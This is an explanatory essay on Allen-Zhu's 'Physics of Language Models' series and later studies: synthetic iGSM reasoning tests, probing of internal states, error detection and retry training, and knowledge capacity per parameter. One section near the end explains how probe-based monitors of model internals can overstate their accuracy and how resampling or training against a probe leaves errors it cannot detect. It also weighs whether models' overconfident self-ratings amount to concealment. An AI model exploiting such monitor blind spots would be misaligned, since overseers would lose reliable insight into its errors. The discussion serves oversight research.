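# What Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's "Physics of Language Models" implies about AI capabilities

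## Do the models in these experiments reason or memorize?

*Physics of Language Models* is a series of papers about how language models learn. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who had previously worked on the mathematical theory of deep learning, began it with Yuanzhi Li in 2023, and he and his co-authors ran most of the experiments at Meta's FAIR lab. Part 1 covers the grammatical structure of language, Part 2 covers reasoning in grade-school math, Part 3 covers how models store and use facts, and Part 4 covers network architecture. The series aims to discover "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models) by varying the training data under controlled conditions, according to the abstract of an ICML tutorial on it.

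A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development, researchers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a large body of text well. When given a math problem, a model usually writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. To find information that the written steps may not show, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal states to test whether those states encode a given fact.

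It is hard to apply any of this to a commercial model because outsiders do not know what it was trained on. GSM8K, long the standard benchmark of school word problems, has been on the web for years, so if a model solves one of its problems, the pretraining data may have included that problem or the same one with other numbers. Allen-Zhu and his co-authors avoid this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on program-generated text, so they know everything each model has seen.

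### The iGSM problems

The reasoning experiments start with Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024). Its problems come from a generator called iGSM, which imitates GSM8K but strips out common sense and hard arithmetic, leaving the work of tracing which quantity depends on which. A small problem in the same spirit has four sentences:

- Valley School has 5 times as many art rooms as each music room has satchels.
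- Hill School has as many art rooms as a music room's satchels and an art room's rucksacks put together.
- Each art room has 13 rucksacks.
- Each music room has 17 satchels.

The question is how many art rooms Hill School has. The text is based on a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity calculated from it. Here, arrows run from the satchels and the rucksacks to Hill School's art rooms, and from the satchels to Valley School's art rooms. The generator draws such a graph at random, writes one sentence per stated quantity and shuffles the sentences, so their order doesn't help solve the problem. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

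The model solution sets satchels to 17 and rucksacks to 13, then adds them to find Hill School's art rooms, which gives 30, or 7 modulo 23. That takes three operations, since setting a quantity to a given number counts as one. The solution leaves out Valley School because the question does not need it. Real iGSM problems also require totals that no sentence states. If the question were how many bags Hill School has, the solver would multiply 7 art rooms by 13 rucksacks to get 91, or 22 modulo 23. The solver would also need to have learned from other problems that a rucksack is a bag.

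Ye and colleagues built two sets of problems. In the medium set, each problem states at most 20 quantities, and training solutions take at most 15 operations. In the hard set, the limits are 28 quantities and 21 operations. The model is a variant of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with 12 layers and somewhat over 100 million parameters.

Several safeguards make it implausible that the models solve these problems by memorization. A solution's template is what remains after the numbers, names and choice of letters are blanked out. Hard problems of 21 operations have at least 90 trillion different templates, by an estimate based on how often templates repeat in large samples, and a network with some hundred million parameters cannot store that many. Each template is also assigned to either training or testing by its hash, a kind of numerical fingerprint, so no test problem shares a template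 with a training problem. The strictest test uses problems of 28 to 32 operations, longer than any in the hard set's training data.

### Accuracy beyond the training range

A program checks every step as well as the answer, and a solution counts only if all of it is right. The model is close to perfect on hard problems within the training range, solving 99.4% of those with 21 operations. For longer problems, the follow-up, Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reports accuracy of 94.9% at 28 operations, 91.4% at 30 and 84.0% at 32.

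The model has seen every kind of step before, but it cannot have seen these sequences of steps, and looking up a stored template would not produce them. So it is using some general procedure, though a less reliable one than a computer program would use. If the model's error rate per operation were constant, 99.4% accuracy at 21 operations would imply about 99% at 32. The actual accuracy is 84%, which means the error rate per operation rises from roughly 0.03% to 0.5%. Longer problems offer more chances to go wrong, but most of the loss comes from the procedure itself getting worse as problems move away from the training range.

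A retest in September 2026 found a much steeper fall. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models on the medium set with the published recipe and got these percentages:

| Operations | Original: every step valid | Retest: every step valid and answer right | Retest: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (longest in training) | 99.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
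| 21 | 87.9 | 68.1 | 77.8 |
| 22 | 84.0 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| 23 | 76.8 | 39.7 | 58.0 |

Doubling the training barely helped, and two runs of the same recipe differed by ten points in answer accuracy on problems with 23 operations. It is unclear why these results differ from the original figures. The basic finding still holds, because a model could not write 23 valid steps in a row by luck on two problems in five. But how long a problem the procedure can handle seems to depend considerably on the individual training run.

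The retest also checked whether correct answers came from correct derivations. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers followed a solution that failed the checks. About half of those solutions had correct arithmetic and defined every symbol but broke the problem's dependencies, typically by using the wrong quantity in some step. The final answer was usually still correct because the wrong quantity happened to have the right value, or because a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences must be more common with 23 possible values than in ordinary arithmetic, so the percentage probably does not apply to other kinds of problem. The result is still a good reason to distrust any benchmark that measures reasoning by scoring only the final answer.

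### Solutions without needless steps

Ye and colleagues put particular weight on a second observation, that their models' solutions contain almost no unnecessary steps. On ordinary test problems the average number rounds to zero, although the models could have computed every available quantity until they reached the requested one. A model that writes one step after another and never erases can only avoid unnecessary steps if it determines, before each step, whether that step is needed. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model plans before it writes.

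Puduppully and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks, and they are partly right, because the training solutions also contained only necessary steps. When they trained models on solutions that work out every quantity, only 40% of the models' solutions to 15-operation problems had no needless steps, against 99.9% for models trained on minimal solutions. The models therefore learn brevity from their data. That alone does not rule out planning, because a model still has to work out which steps a short solution can omit.

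Their stronger argument is that every training question asks for the quantity at the end of the chain of dependencies, so a model that always computes toward the end of the chain will look as if it were attending to the question. To test this, they kept the text of the problems and changed only the question. Part 2.1 had also run this test. Among correctly answered problems of 20 operations, the share with needless steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the needless quantities lay on the path to the quantity the original question had asked for.

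Puduppully and colleagues take this to mean that minimality fails once the question changes, which seems too strong. Even in the harder version, about nine in ten correct solutions left out everything irrelevant to the new question. A model that always worked toward the end of the chain, whatever the question, would not do that. The model seems to choose its steps based on the question, with a bias toward the kind of question it was trained on.

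### Reading the network's internal states

Ye and colleagues use probes to look for the plan itself. They freeze the trained model and cut a problem off at a chosen point, such as between the question and the first step of the solution. Then they append the name of one quantity between two marker tokens. A linear classifier takes the network's last-layer state at the closing marker and predicts, for instance, whether that quantity is necessary for the answer. Besides the classifier, they train only a small adjustment to the input layer, so that the frozen network can process the unfamiliar format.

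Before the first step appears, the probe picks out the necessary quantities with 99.6% accuracy on hard problems of 21 operations and 95.5% at 32. Another probe takes two names and predicts whether one quantity depends on the other, directly or through a chain. It works before any question has appeared, and it is right about 99% of the time both for pairs that depend on each other and for pairs that do not. (Reporting these separately matters, since a probe that always answered "no" would score 83% overall.)

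This dependency map covers quantities that no solution ever uses. Allen-Zhu and his coauthors call it, to their knowledge, the first evidence of a language model learning skills beyond those its training data require, and they suggest it may hint at where the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence) could come from. That is a large claim to base on a by-product. A model processes text from left to right, so when the question comes last, it cannot determine in advance which quantities will matter, and mapping all of them is useful preparation. But this does not fully explain the result, because the probes did about as well on models trained with the question first, where no such preparation is necessary.

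A probe's success reveals little about the network if the classifier has enough freedom to learn the task by itself. To check for this, Ye and colleagues ran the same procedure on a randomly initialized network with the same architecture, and the probes did much worse. The information therefore comes from what the model learned. But the control cannot show whether the trained network already contains the answer or only gives the probe better features from which to compute it. The network also processes the appended name through all its layers before the classifier receives anything, so it may work out a quantity's status only when the name arrives. The results are equally compatible with a full list that exists in advance, which is how Ye and colleagues describe it, and with an ability to work out each quantity's status on demand.

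More important, information that a probe can decode may play no part in producing the output. Part 2.1 offers only correlational evidence that it does. On hard problems with a changed question, the probe classified around 90% of quantities correctly overall. But when the model wrote down an unnecessary quantity, the probe had misclassified it as necessary about 80% of the time. Part 2.1 also finds a similar link for wrong steps. If the probe and the output go wrong in the same places, they probably draw on the same internal state. Proving that the model uses this state would require changing it and checking whether the solution changes too. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind for language models more generally. It finds that the structure of a dependency graph (a directed acyclic graph, or DAG) can be decoded from hidden states while a model reasons, and that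 artificially strengthening that structure can improve what the model does next.

### The dispute over "true" reasoning

In Part 2.1, a small GPT-2 trained only on next-token prediction learned a procedure that works on problems with new structures and greater lengths than those in its training data. Because the training data are known, this one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, made by some sceptics, that next-token prediction can only produce a collage of remembered text. The experiment offers no evidence about whether a given commercial model used such a procedure on a given problem.

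The best-known sceptical tests address that separate matter. In 2024 researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and varies the details. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the models' accuracy varied widely between versions of the same problem and dropped sharply when a problem contained an irrelevant clause. This was good evidence that the models of 2024 were brittle. But every iGSM model trains on problems with irrelevant sentences and learns to ignore them, which suggests that the earlier models' weakness came from their training rather than their architecture.

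Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size. Critics replied that some of the required solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Even where the test is sound, the iGSM results suggest that a collapse on long problems is poor evidence that a model had no general procedure for short ones. Puduppully and colleagues measured a steep drop with length in models that demonstrably had a general procedure.

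Since then the strongest evidence against pure memorization has come from open problems in mathematics rather than controlled experiments. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) described dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI or with heavy AI assistance, including the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved in November. Open problems serve the same purpose as the separation of templates in iGSM, because no finished solution exists for a model to have read. These results make it much harder to claim that language models only recite. They are less informative than iGSM about mechanism, since outsiders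 know neither the models' training data nor their internal states, and the solutions may rely heavily on techniques from the existing literature.

### The objection that these are toy models

Ye and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They decline to claim that their findings apply directly to large models such as GPT-4 or to harder mathematics, and they concede that iGSM may look very different from ordinary pretraining data. But they note that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the leading models when they wrote, made the same sorts of mistake on iGSM problems as the models in their experiments, computing quantities that were unnecessary or not yet computable. This suggests that the findings may extend to larger models, but similar errors can have different causes, and they could not probe GPT-4 or GPT-4o to check.

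Later studies have used iGSM in more realistic settings. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text, with 0.09% of it replaced by iGSM problems. The model became significantly better at such problems than the original. It also solved some that were longer than any it had seen, though this effect was small, if statistically significant. In one published example, it wrote the shortest possible solution to an 11-step problem. This is the most direct sign so far that the length result does not depend on training only on iGSM, though the effect is far smaller than the 84% reached on the hard set.

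Other work has borrowed the generator without the claims about reasoning. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the number of operations to explain how the difficulty of fine-tuning examples affects Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. GSM-Infinite, a 2025 benchmark that Puduppully and colleagues describe, builds on a similar graph construction but drops the arithmetic modulo 23. It tests existing pretrained models, whose accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve as the number of operations increases.

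Allen-Zhu answers the objection in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025). He took predictions about architecture from synthetic experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters and tested them in 64 pretraining runs. These runs trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and the largest runs cost roughly $100,000 each. He dated the manuscript December 2025, when the code and results were public, and posted it in November 2026.

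The main prediction was about Canon layers, small additions to a network that mix each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it. In all four settings with Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The gains were modest, 0.8 to 1.5 points, but at 8 billion parameters the Canon model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A second prediction also held. With Canon layers, gated linear attention, a simple alternative to the Transformer, caught up with the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet and overtook Mamba2, another rival. Allen-Zhu concludes that the small-scale predictions "largely hold at scale".

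Allen-Zhu's more provocative claim is that small synthetic experiments can be more informative than ordinary pretraining. At the scale most academic groups can afford, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, noise had hidden nearly all of these differences between architectures. The new runs support his claim for Canon layers, although he was checking his own predictions and varied learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. Rankings of architectures are also a different kind of finding from the results on planning and dependency maps. Nobody has yet repeated the probing experiments of Part 2.1 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, and the models of that size in the new runs did poorly on simple two-hop questions.

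## Do language models know when they have made a mistake?

The most common error in iGSM is to start on a quantity before calculating the others it depends on. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then does the arithmetic. In the school example above, a model might start on Hill School's art rooms before it has calculated the values for satchels and rucksacks that the sum requires. Because the model cannot delete what it has written, naming a quantity too early spoils the solution.

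### One measurement, two readings

Ye and colleagues trained a probe called can_next to test whether the network's internal state reflects such an error. Given the name of a quantity at the end of a solution sentence, the probe predicts whether the next step could compute it, that is, whether everything it depends on already has a value. The probe is about 99% accurate on randomly chosen quantities, even in problems with 32 operations. The network had trained only on correct solutions, so it had never seen a quantity named before it could be computed.

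The probe does much worse on the mistakes that the model actually makes. Ye and colleagues took failed solutions in which the first error was to state a quantity that could not be computed yet, and ran the probe on that quantity. The probe returned "not ready" for 57% to 67% of these quantities on the hard set and 65% to 77% on the medium set. On medium problems with 23 operations, for example, 667 of 4,096 solutions first went wrong in this way, and the probe detected 473 of these errors.

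Most quantities in a problem are probably easy to classify, and the model rarely names those too early. Its mistakes come from the harder ones, where the probe is also likely to be wrong. This would help explain the drop from 99%.

Parts 2.1 and 2.2 draw nearly opposite lessons from these figures. Part 2.1 treats the misses as evidence that errors begin in a faulty internal state rather than in the randomness of generation. Part 2.2 focuses on the hits, which it rounds to 60%, and concludes that the model is often "regretful" once it has named the wrong quantity. It presents this finding as a corollary of Part 2.1, with no new measurement to support it.

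Both readings can be partly right, since they concern different mistakes. The can_next probe's error rate rises from about 1% to between 23% and 43% when the model makes a mistake, a strong association that supports Part 2.1. But Part 2.1 overstates the result when it says that errors "mainly" stem from wrong internal predictions. The evidence supports only "many", because can_next was right about most of the errors, and a second probe, which tests whether a quantity is both ready and necessary, was wrong in roughly half the cases.

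The probe's false-alarm rate is a more useful comparison for the 60% in Part 2.2 than the coin flip that Ye and colleagues use. In tests on quantities that the answer does not need, the probe labeled a ready quantity "not ready" less than 2% of the time, so a "not ready" label is real evidence of an error. The word "regret", however, implies that the model's internal state changes after it names the quantity, and nobody compared the state before and after. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network first spreads its attention over many candidates and can check one properly only after naming it, which is plausible but untested.

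They also call the detector lightweight. The original version adjusts very few parameters, but its training used a quarter to a half as many tokens as pretraining. A second version needed only 0.25% as many and was also about 99% accurate, but it made small changes inside the network's attention layers. In both cases, detecting errors takes little beyond what the model learned from correct solutions.

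### Correcting errors takes different training

If the internal state often signals an error, the simplest response is to back up and try again. Ye and colleagues ran the probe after every sentence. Whenever it signaled an error, they deleted the sentence and had the model randomly generate another, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Retrying still did better than beam search, a standard method that keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most likely one. Beam search barely helped, even with 32 candidates.

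The gain is surprisingly small, given that repairing all 473 errors the probe caught could have raised accuracy by more than 11 points. A perfect error detector, used in the same way, did improve accuracy substantially, so the model could often produce a good alternative. The gain from the probe is probably small because repeated sampling stops at the first sentence the probe accepts, and some of those sentences contain errors the probe misses.

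Ye and colleagues then changed the pretraining data. To make retry data, a program inserts, with a fixed probability before each solution step, a wrong quantity and a marker that means "go back", and then gives the correct step. They kept the number of training tokens equal, so models trained on retry data saw fewer problems. The table gives accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations, where the question follows the problem text.

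| Method | Every step correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on error-free data | 78 |
| Same model, resampling when the probe signals an error | 80 |
| Same model, LoRA fine-tuning on retry data (20% error rate) | 63–79 |
| Same model, full fine-tuning on retry data (20% error rate) | 88 |
| Pretraining on retry data, 20% error rate | 88–92 |
| Pretraining on retry data, 50% error rate | 94–95 |

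Small gaps in the table may be noise, since runs in the retest differed by ten points. The gain from retry data is larger than that, and it also appears on the hard set, where accuracy at 32 operations rises from 84% to between 94% and 96%.

When the training data had a 20% error rate, the model still made few mistakes. It went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the correct continuation remained the most likely one at each step, and the model usually picks the most likely one. At 50%, it went back two to four times per problem unless training used masking, which ignores the wrong quantities when adjusting the network. Masking made little difference to accuracy, and the solutions stayed as short as before.

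Real text rarely contains an error followed immediately by its correction, because writers delete their mistakes. So Ye and colleagues also tested a substitute that is easier to produce. They took a correct solution, inserted a quantity from a later step as a fake mistake, and then returned to the correct step. This requires no understanding of the problem, and some of the "mistakes" are not wrong. With fake mistakes inserted at a 20% rate, accuracy was 91%, about as good as with real errors. At a 50% rate, accuracy fell to 61%, well below that of the original model.

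The most consequential result is that LoRA fine-tuning did not significantly improve a model pretrained on error-free data, even when Ye and colleagues gave it as much retry data as they usefully could. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model and trains only small additions to some of its weight matrices. The smallest additions made the model worse. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that correction is a separate skill, perhaps because the model has to revise its internal computation to find an alternative, and they advise putting retry data into pretraining.

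These experiments give good support for the distinction between detecting and correcting errors, but weaker support for the advice about when to train a model on corrections. The LoRA runs changed only the embeddings and two kinds of attention matrix, so they may have failed partly because the other weights were frozen. These models had also never seen a correction, unlike a model pretrained on the web.

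### Error signals in larger models

Part 2.2 appeared in August 2024, shortly before OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models common. These models write long chains of thought in which they often check their work and change course. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed several open reasoning models each time they reached an intermediate answer. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores on math were mostly around 0.8 or higher, and passed 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems. Stopping the model once the probe rated an answer as very likely correct saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so the models were not fully using information they had.

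This agrees with Part 2.2 that mistakes are easy to detect, with two qualifications. The same kind of probe did much worse on a comparable model without reasoning training, which suggests that such training strengthens the signal. Also, for one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on math problems scored only 0.63 on logic puzzles.

Models' outputs often don't reflect a signal of this kind. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a chain of thought was correct, with an AUROC of 0.95. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for correct ones. The probe already reached 0.79 at the first step, where it may have been detecting the difficulty of the problem rather than an error. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal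 to correct the errors, and describe it as diagnostic rather than causal.

That conclusion may not hold everywhere. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. When asked to check its answers, the model confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. A probe of the model's internal state at the line break after each wrong answer predicted well whether the model would later flag it. When the researchers corrupted the answer inside the network, restoring the internal state at that line break also restored error detection. The iGSM studies lack this kind of causal evidence. Correction was again harder to predict than detection. The probe predicted which revised answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.61, though the model's outward signals did no better than chance.

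For simple arithmetic, an outside program can use the signal. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) used a probe to detect wrong additions with over 90% accuracy, and improved results by prompting the model again at the steps the probe flagged. This resembles the resampling experiment in Part 2.2, but a second attempt is more likely to succeed on this task.

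### Where backtracking comes from

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that, without such outside help, asking a model to fix its own work within a single conversation is unreliable at best and sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models that fail to correct an error lack the ability or have it but don't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate at correcting the error was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, and fine-tuning with LoRA on only 5,306 examples of error correction removed 76%.

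Fine-tuning with LoRA only had to bring out an existing ability in Tsui's models, which could already correct the same errors when a user made them. The iGSM models in Part 2.2 had no such ability, so the two results need not conflict. Tsui's main figures also come from planted errors. When he showed models their own uncorrected errors, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so prompting alone would leave most natural mistakes in place.

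Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raises the same question of whether training creates a skill or amplifies an existing one. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which cites Part 2.2 among earlier work on training with self-correction, compares two 3-billion-parameter base models given identical reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked far more often than Llama.

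When Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples that included backtracking before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of math text rich in such behaviors also worked, while similar text without them did not. This supports the central claim of Part 2.2, that a model must learn self-correction from its training data, since reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that sometimes occurs. But it weakens the advice to teach self-correction in pretraining, because a small amount of training afterwards was enough.

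Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a possible mechanism in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, which does not cite the series. They identified a direction in the internal states of the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it to the states of a reasoning model built on Llama made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's states did not. Fine-tuning apparently taught the reasoning model to respond to something the base model already represented. The direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, so it is unclear what it represents, and it would be premature to call it an error signal.

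### Implications for honesty and oversight

Researchers who want to catch errors that a model does not report have good reason to look at its internal states. But the iGSM figures also show that a monitor of those states can seem more accurate than it is. A can_next probe would score 99% on random quantities, yet miss about a third of the model's actual first mistakes. A fair test has to use errors that the model makes in normal operation. Planted errors are a doubtful substitute, because Tsui's models did much worse on their own errors.

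A model's failure to report an internal signal of error is not in itself evidence of dishonesty. An iGSM model trained on error-free solutions has no way to express that a step was wrong. Yuan and colleagues asked the chat models they tested to rate their confidence, which gave those models a way to express doubt. Their high ratings for wrong answers are a failure of honesty in the practical sense that users cannot rely on the ratings. Showing that the models concealed anything would also require evidence that the signal was available to the process that produced the rating and that the model misreported it.

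If a developer resamples until a probe raises no alarm, the remaining errors are increasingly ones the probe cannot detect. This is probably why resampling helped so little in Part 2.2. Training a model against the probe could have the same effect, so fewer alarms would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

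## How much can a language model know per parameter?

A model that lacks a fact it needs cannot recover it by checking its work. Nobody can derive a stranger's birthday, for example, so a model can give it only if training has stored it in the parameters. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store and concluded that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits per parameter. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

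### Turning biographies into bits

Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996). They invent people, draw their attributes at random and describe each person in six short sentences. Each sentence has about 50 possible wordings, and the sentence order varies, so a model can train on 1,000 descriptions of the same person with almost no exact repeats. Because the values are random, no pattern predicts them, and the model has to store them.

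The number of bits in a value is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely options. One biography therefore contains:

| Item | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The sixth sentence names the city where the person works. It adds nothing, because the employer determines the city.

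The model must also learn which people exist. Picking out one of the 160 million possible names takes 27.3 bits, but the model doesn't have to keep the names in any order, so it can store the list in far fewer bits per name. If 10 million of the names are in use, or one in 16, each takes roughly 4 bits. That brings the total to about 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits for all 10 million people. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them takes a network of roughly 260 million parameters.

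Networks rarely learn every fact perfectly, so Allen-Zhu and Li give credit for partial knowledge, based on the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If it has narrowed an employer down from 263 candidates to two equally likely ones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains out of 8, and the network gets credit for 7. For N people and P parameters, the capacity ratio is

R = N × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − value loss)] / P

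Each loss is the network's average remaining uncertainty in bits. With perfect recall, the value loss is zero. The name loss can't fall below 23.3 bits when there are 10 million people, because a network generating a name has to spread its probability over all of them. The first bracket then gives the 4 bits per name.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, the top line of this formula is a lower bound on the information in the parameters. The proof is a counting argument. If a network reproduces randomly drawn facts this accurately, its parameters must have enough different settings to distinguish one set of facts from another. The facts have to be random because a designer could build any fixed set into the architecture itself.

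### Conditions behind the 2-bit figure

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. The best networks stored 2 bits per parameter at every scale, and none exceeded 2.3. When the facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the networks learned nearly all of them. Depth, width, the number of attributes per person and the length of their values made little difference. Even removing the feed-forward layers, which are commonly thought to store a Transformer's facts, did not lower the number of bits stored per parameter.

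Other conditions mattered a great deal. The last three figures in this table follow from reported losses of 1.3-fold, 20-fold and 2-fold.

| Condition | Bits of useful knowledge per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 |
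| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of training tokens junk | about 0.05 |
| The same, with useful text marked | about 0.5 |

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording. A single pass through Wikipedia might include 1,000 exposures to the capital of the United States, but only one or two to the founding year of a small town. So for most real facts, 2 bits per parameter is an upper limit.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the networks with 16-bit numbers, and rounding these to 8 bits afterwards did not reduce how many facts the networks held. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it so much that, for a given amount of memory, an 8-bit network holds more facts than a 4-bit network with twice as many parameters. They used only one rounding method, though, and suggest that training with low precision from the start might do better.

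A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, so it needs less computation to run. The one in these experiments used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet stored almost as much knowledge as an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters. How much a model can store seems to depend far more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses for each token.

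The junk in the last two rows was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the network learned almost nothing about them. The junk therefore can't have displaced the useful facts by filling the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning, and more training removed most of it. After 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, the network stored only 1.3 times less about them than it did after 100 exposures without junk. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm.

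Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. The network learned from the data alone to prioritize storing text that followed the token. Allen-Zhu and Li expect web addresses such as wikipedia.org to work the same way, but their test had only one clean source and one useless one, while real websites are mixed.

### Wikipedia in 7 billion parameters

At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. They estimate that Wikipedia has 4.5 billion words and the textbooks have at most 16 billion (100,000 books of 160,000 words each), but they give no measurement of how many bits of knowledge those words contain.

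That assumes less than 0.7 bits per word. The paper's sample biography, padded with phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", has 47.6 bits in 54 words, or almost 0.9 per word. At that density, the whole library would contain 18 billion bits and require 9 billion parameters. But real textbooks repeat each other, and many of their facts can be partly predicted from others, which lowers the count. The claim is plausible as an order of magnitude, but the estimate is too rough to show whether 7 billion parameters would be enough.

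Even if the estimate is right, it describes a model that uses its whole capacity for these facts and was trained on each of them about 1,000 times. A general-purpose model also needs parameters for grammar, programming and other languages. If a model were trained on each fact only 100 times, its capacity for facts would be half as large.

### Stored knowledge and usable knowledge

A model can also store a fact without being able to use it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of the series, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. When the pretraining data had one biography per person, always in the same sentence order, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When the data had five biographies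 per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, it answered 96.6% correctly.

The single-biography model still failed when it was scaled up to 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 per person, and trained for 1,350 passes through the data.

Probes showed why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe's accuracy at recovering the employer was about 2% right after the person's name and stayed there until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. In the model trained on varied text, the probe recovered all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

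A model can also learn to retrieve facts without seeing varied wording for every person. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also made facts about everyone else easier to retrieve.

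The capacity ratio alone is a poor guide to what a model can answer. Part 3.3 includes a version of the data with one fixed biography per person. Models trained on it store only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, but they can retrieve almost none of those facts when questioned. In a separate check on the main, varied data, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could retrieve the facts, with a 1.2-fold loss in accuracy for networks right at the limit of their capacity. The questions required only simple lookups, which are easier than comparing or combining facts.

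### Rival figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of Transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured this capacity using models trained on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn. As the amount of data increased, memorization rose and then leveled off at this limit.

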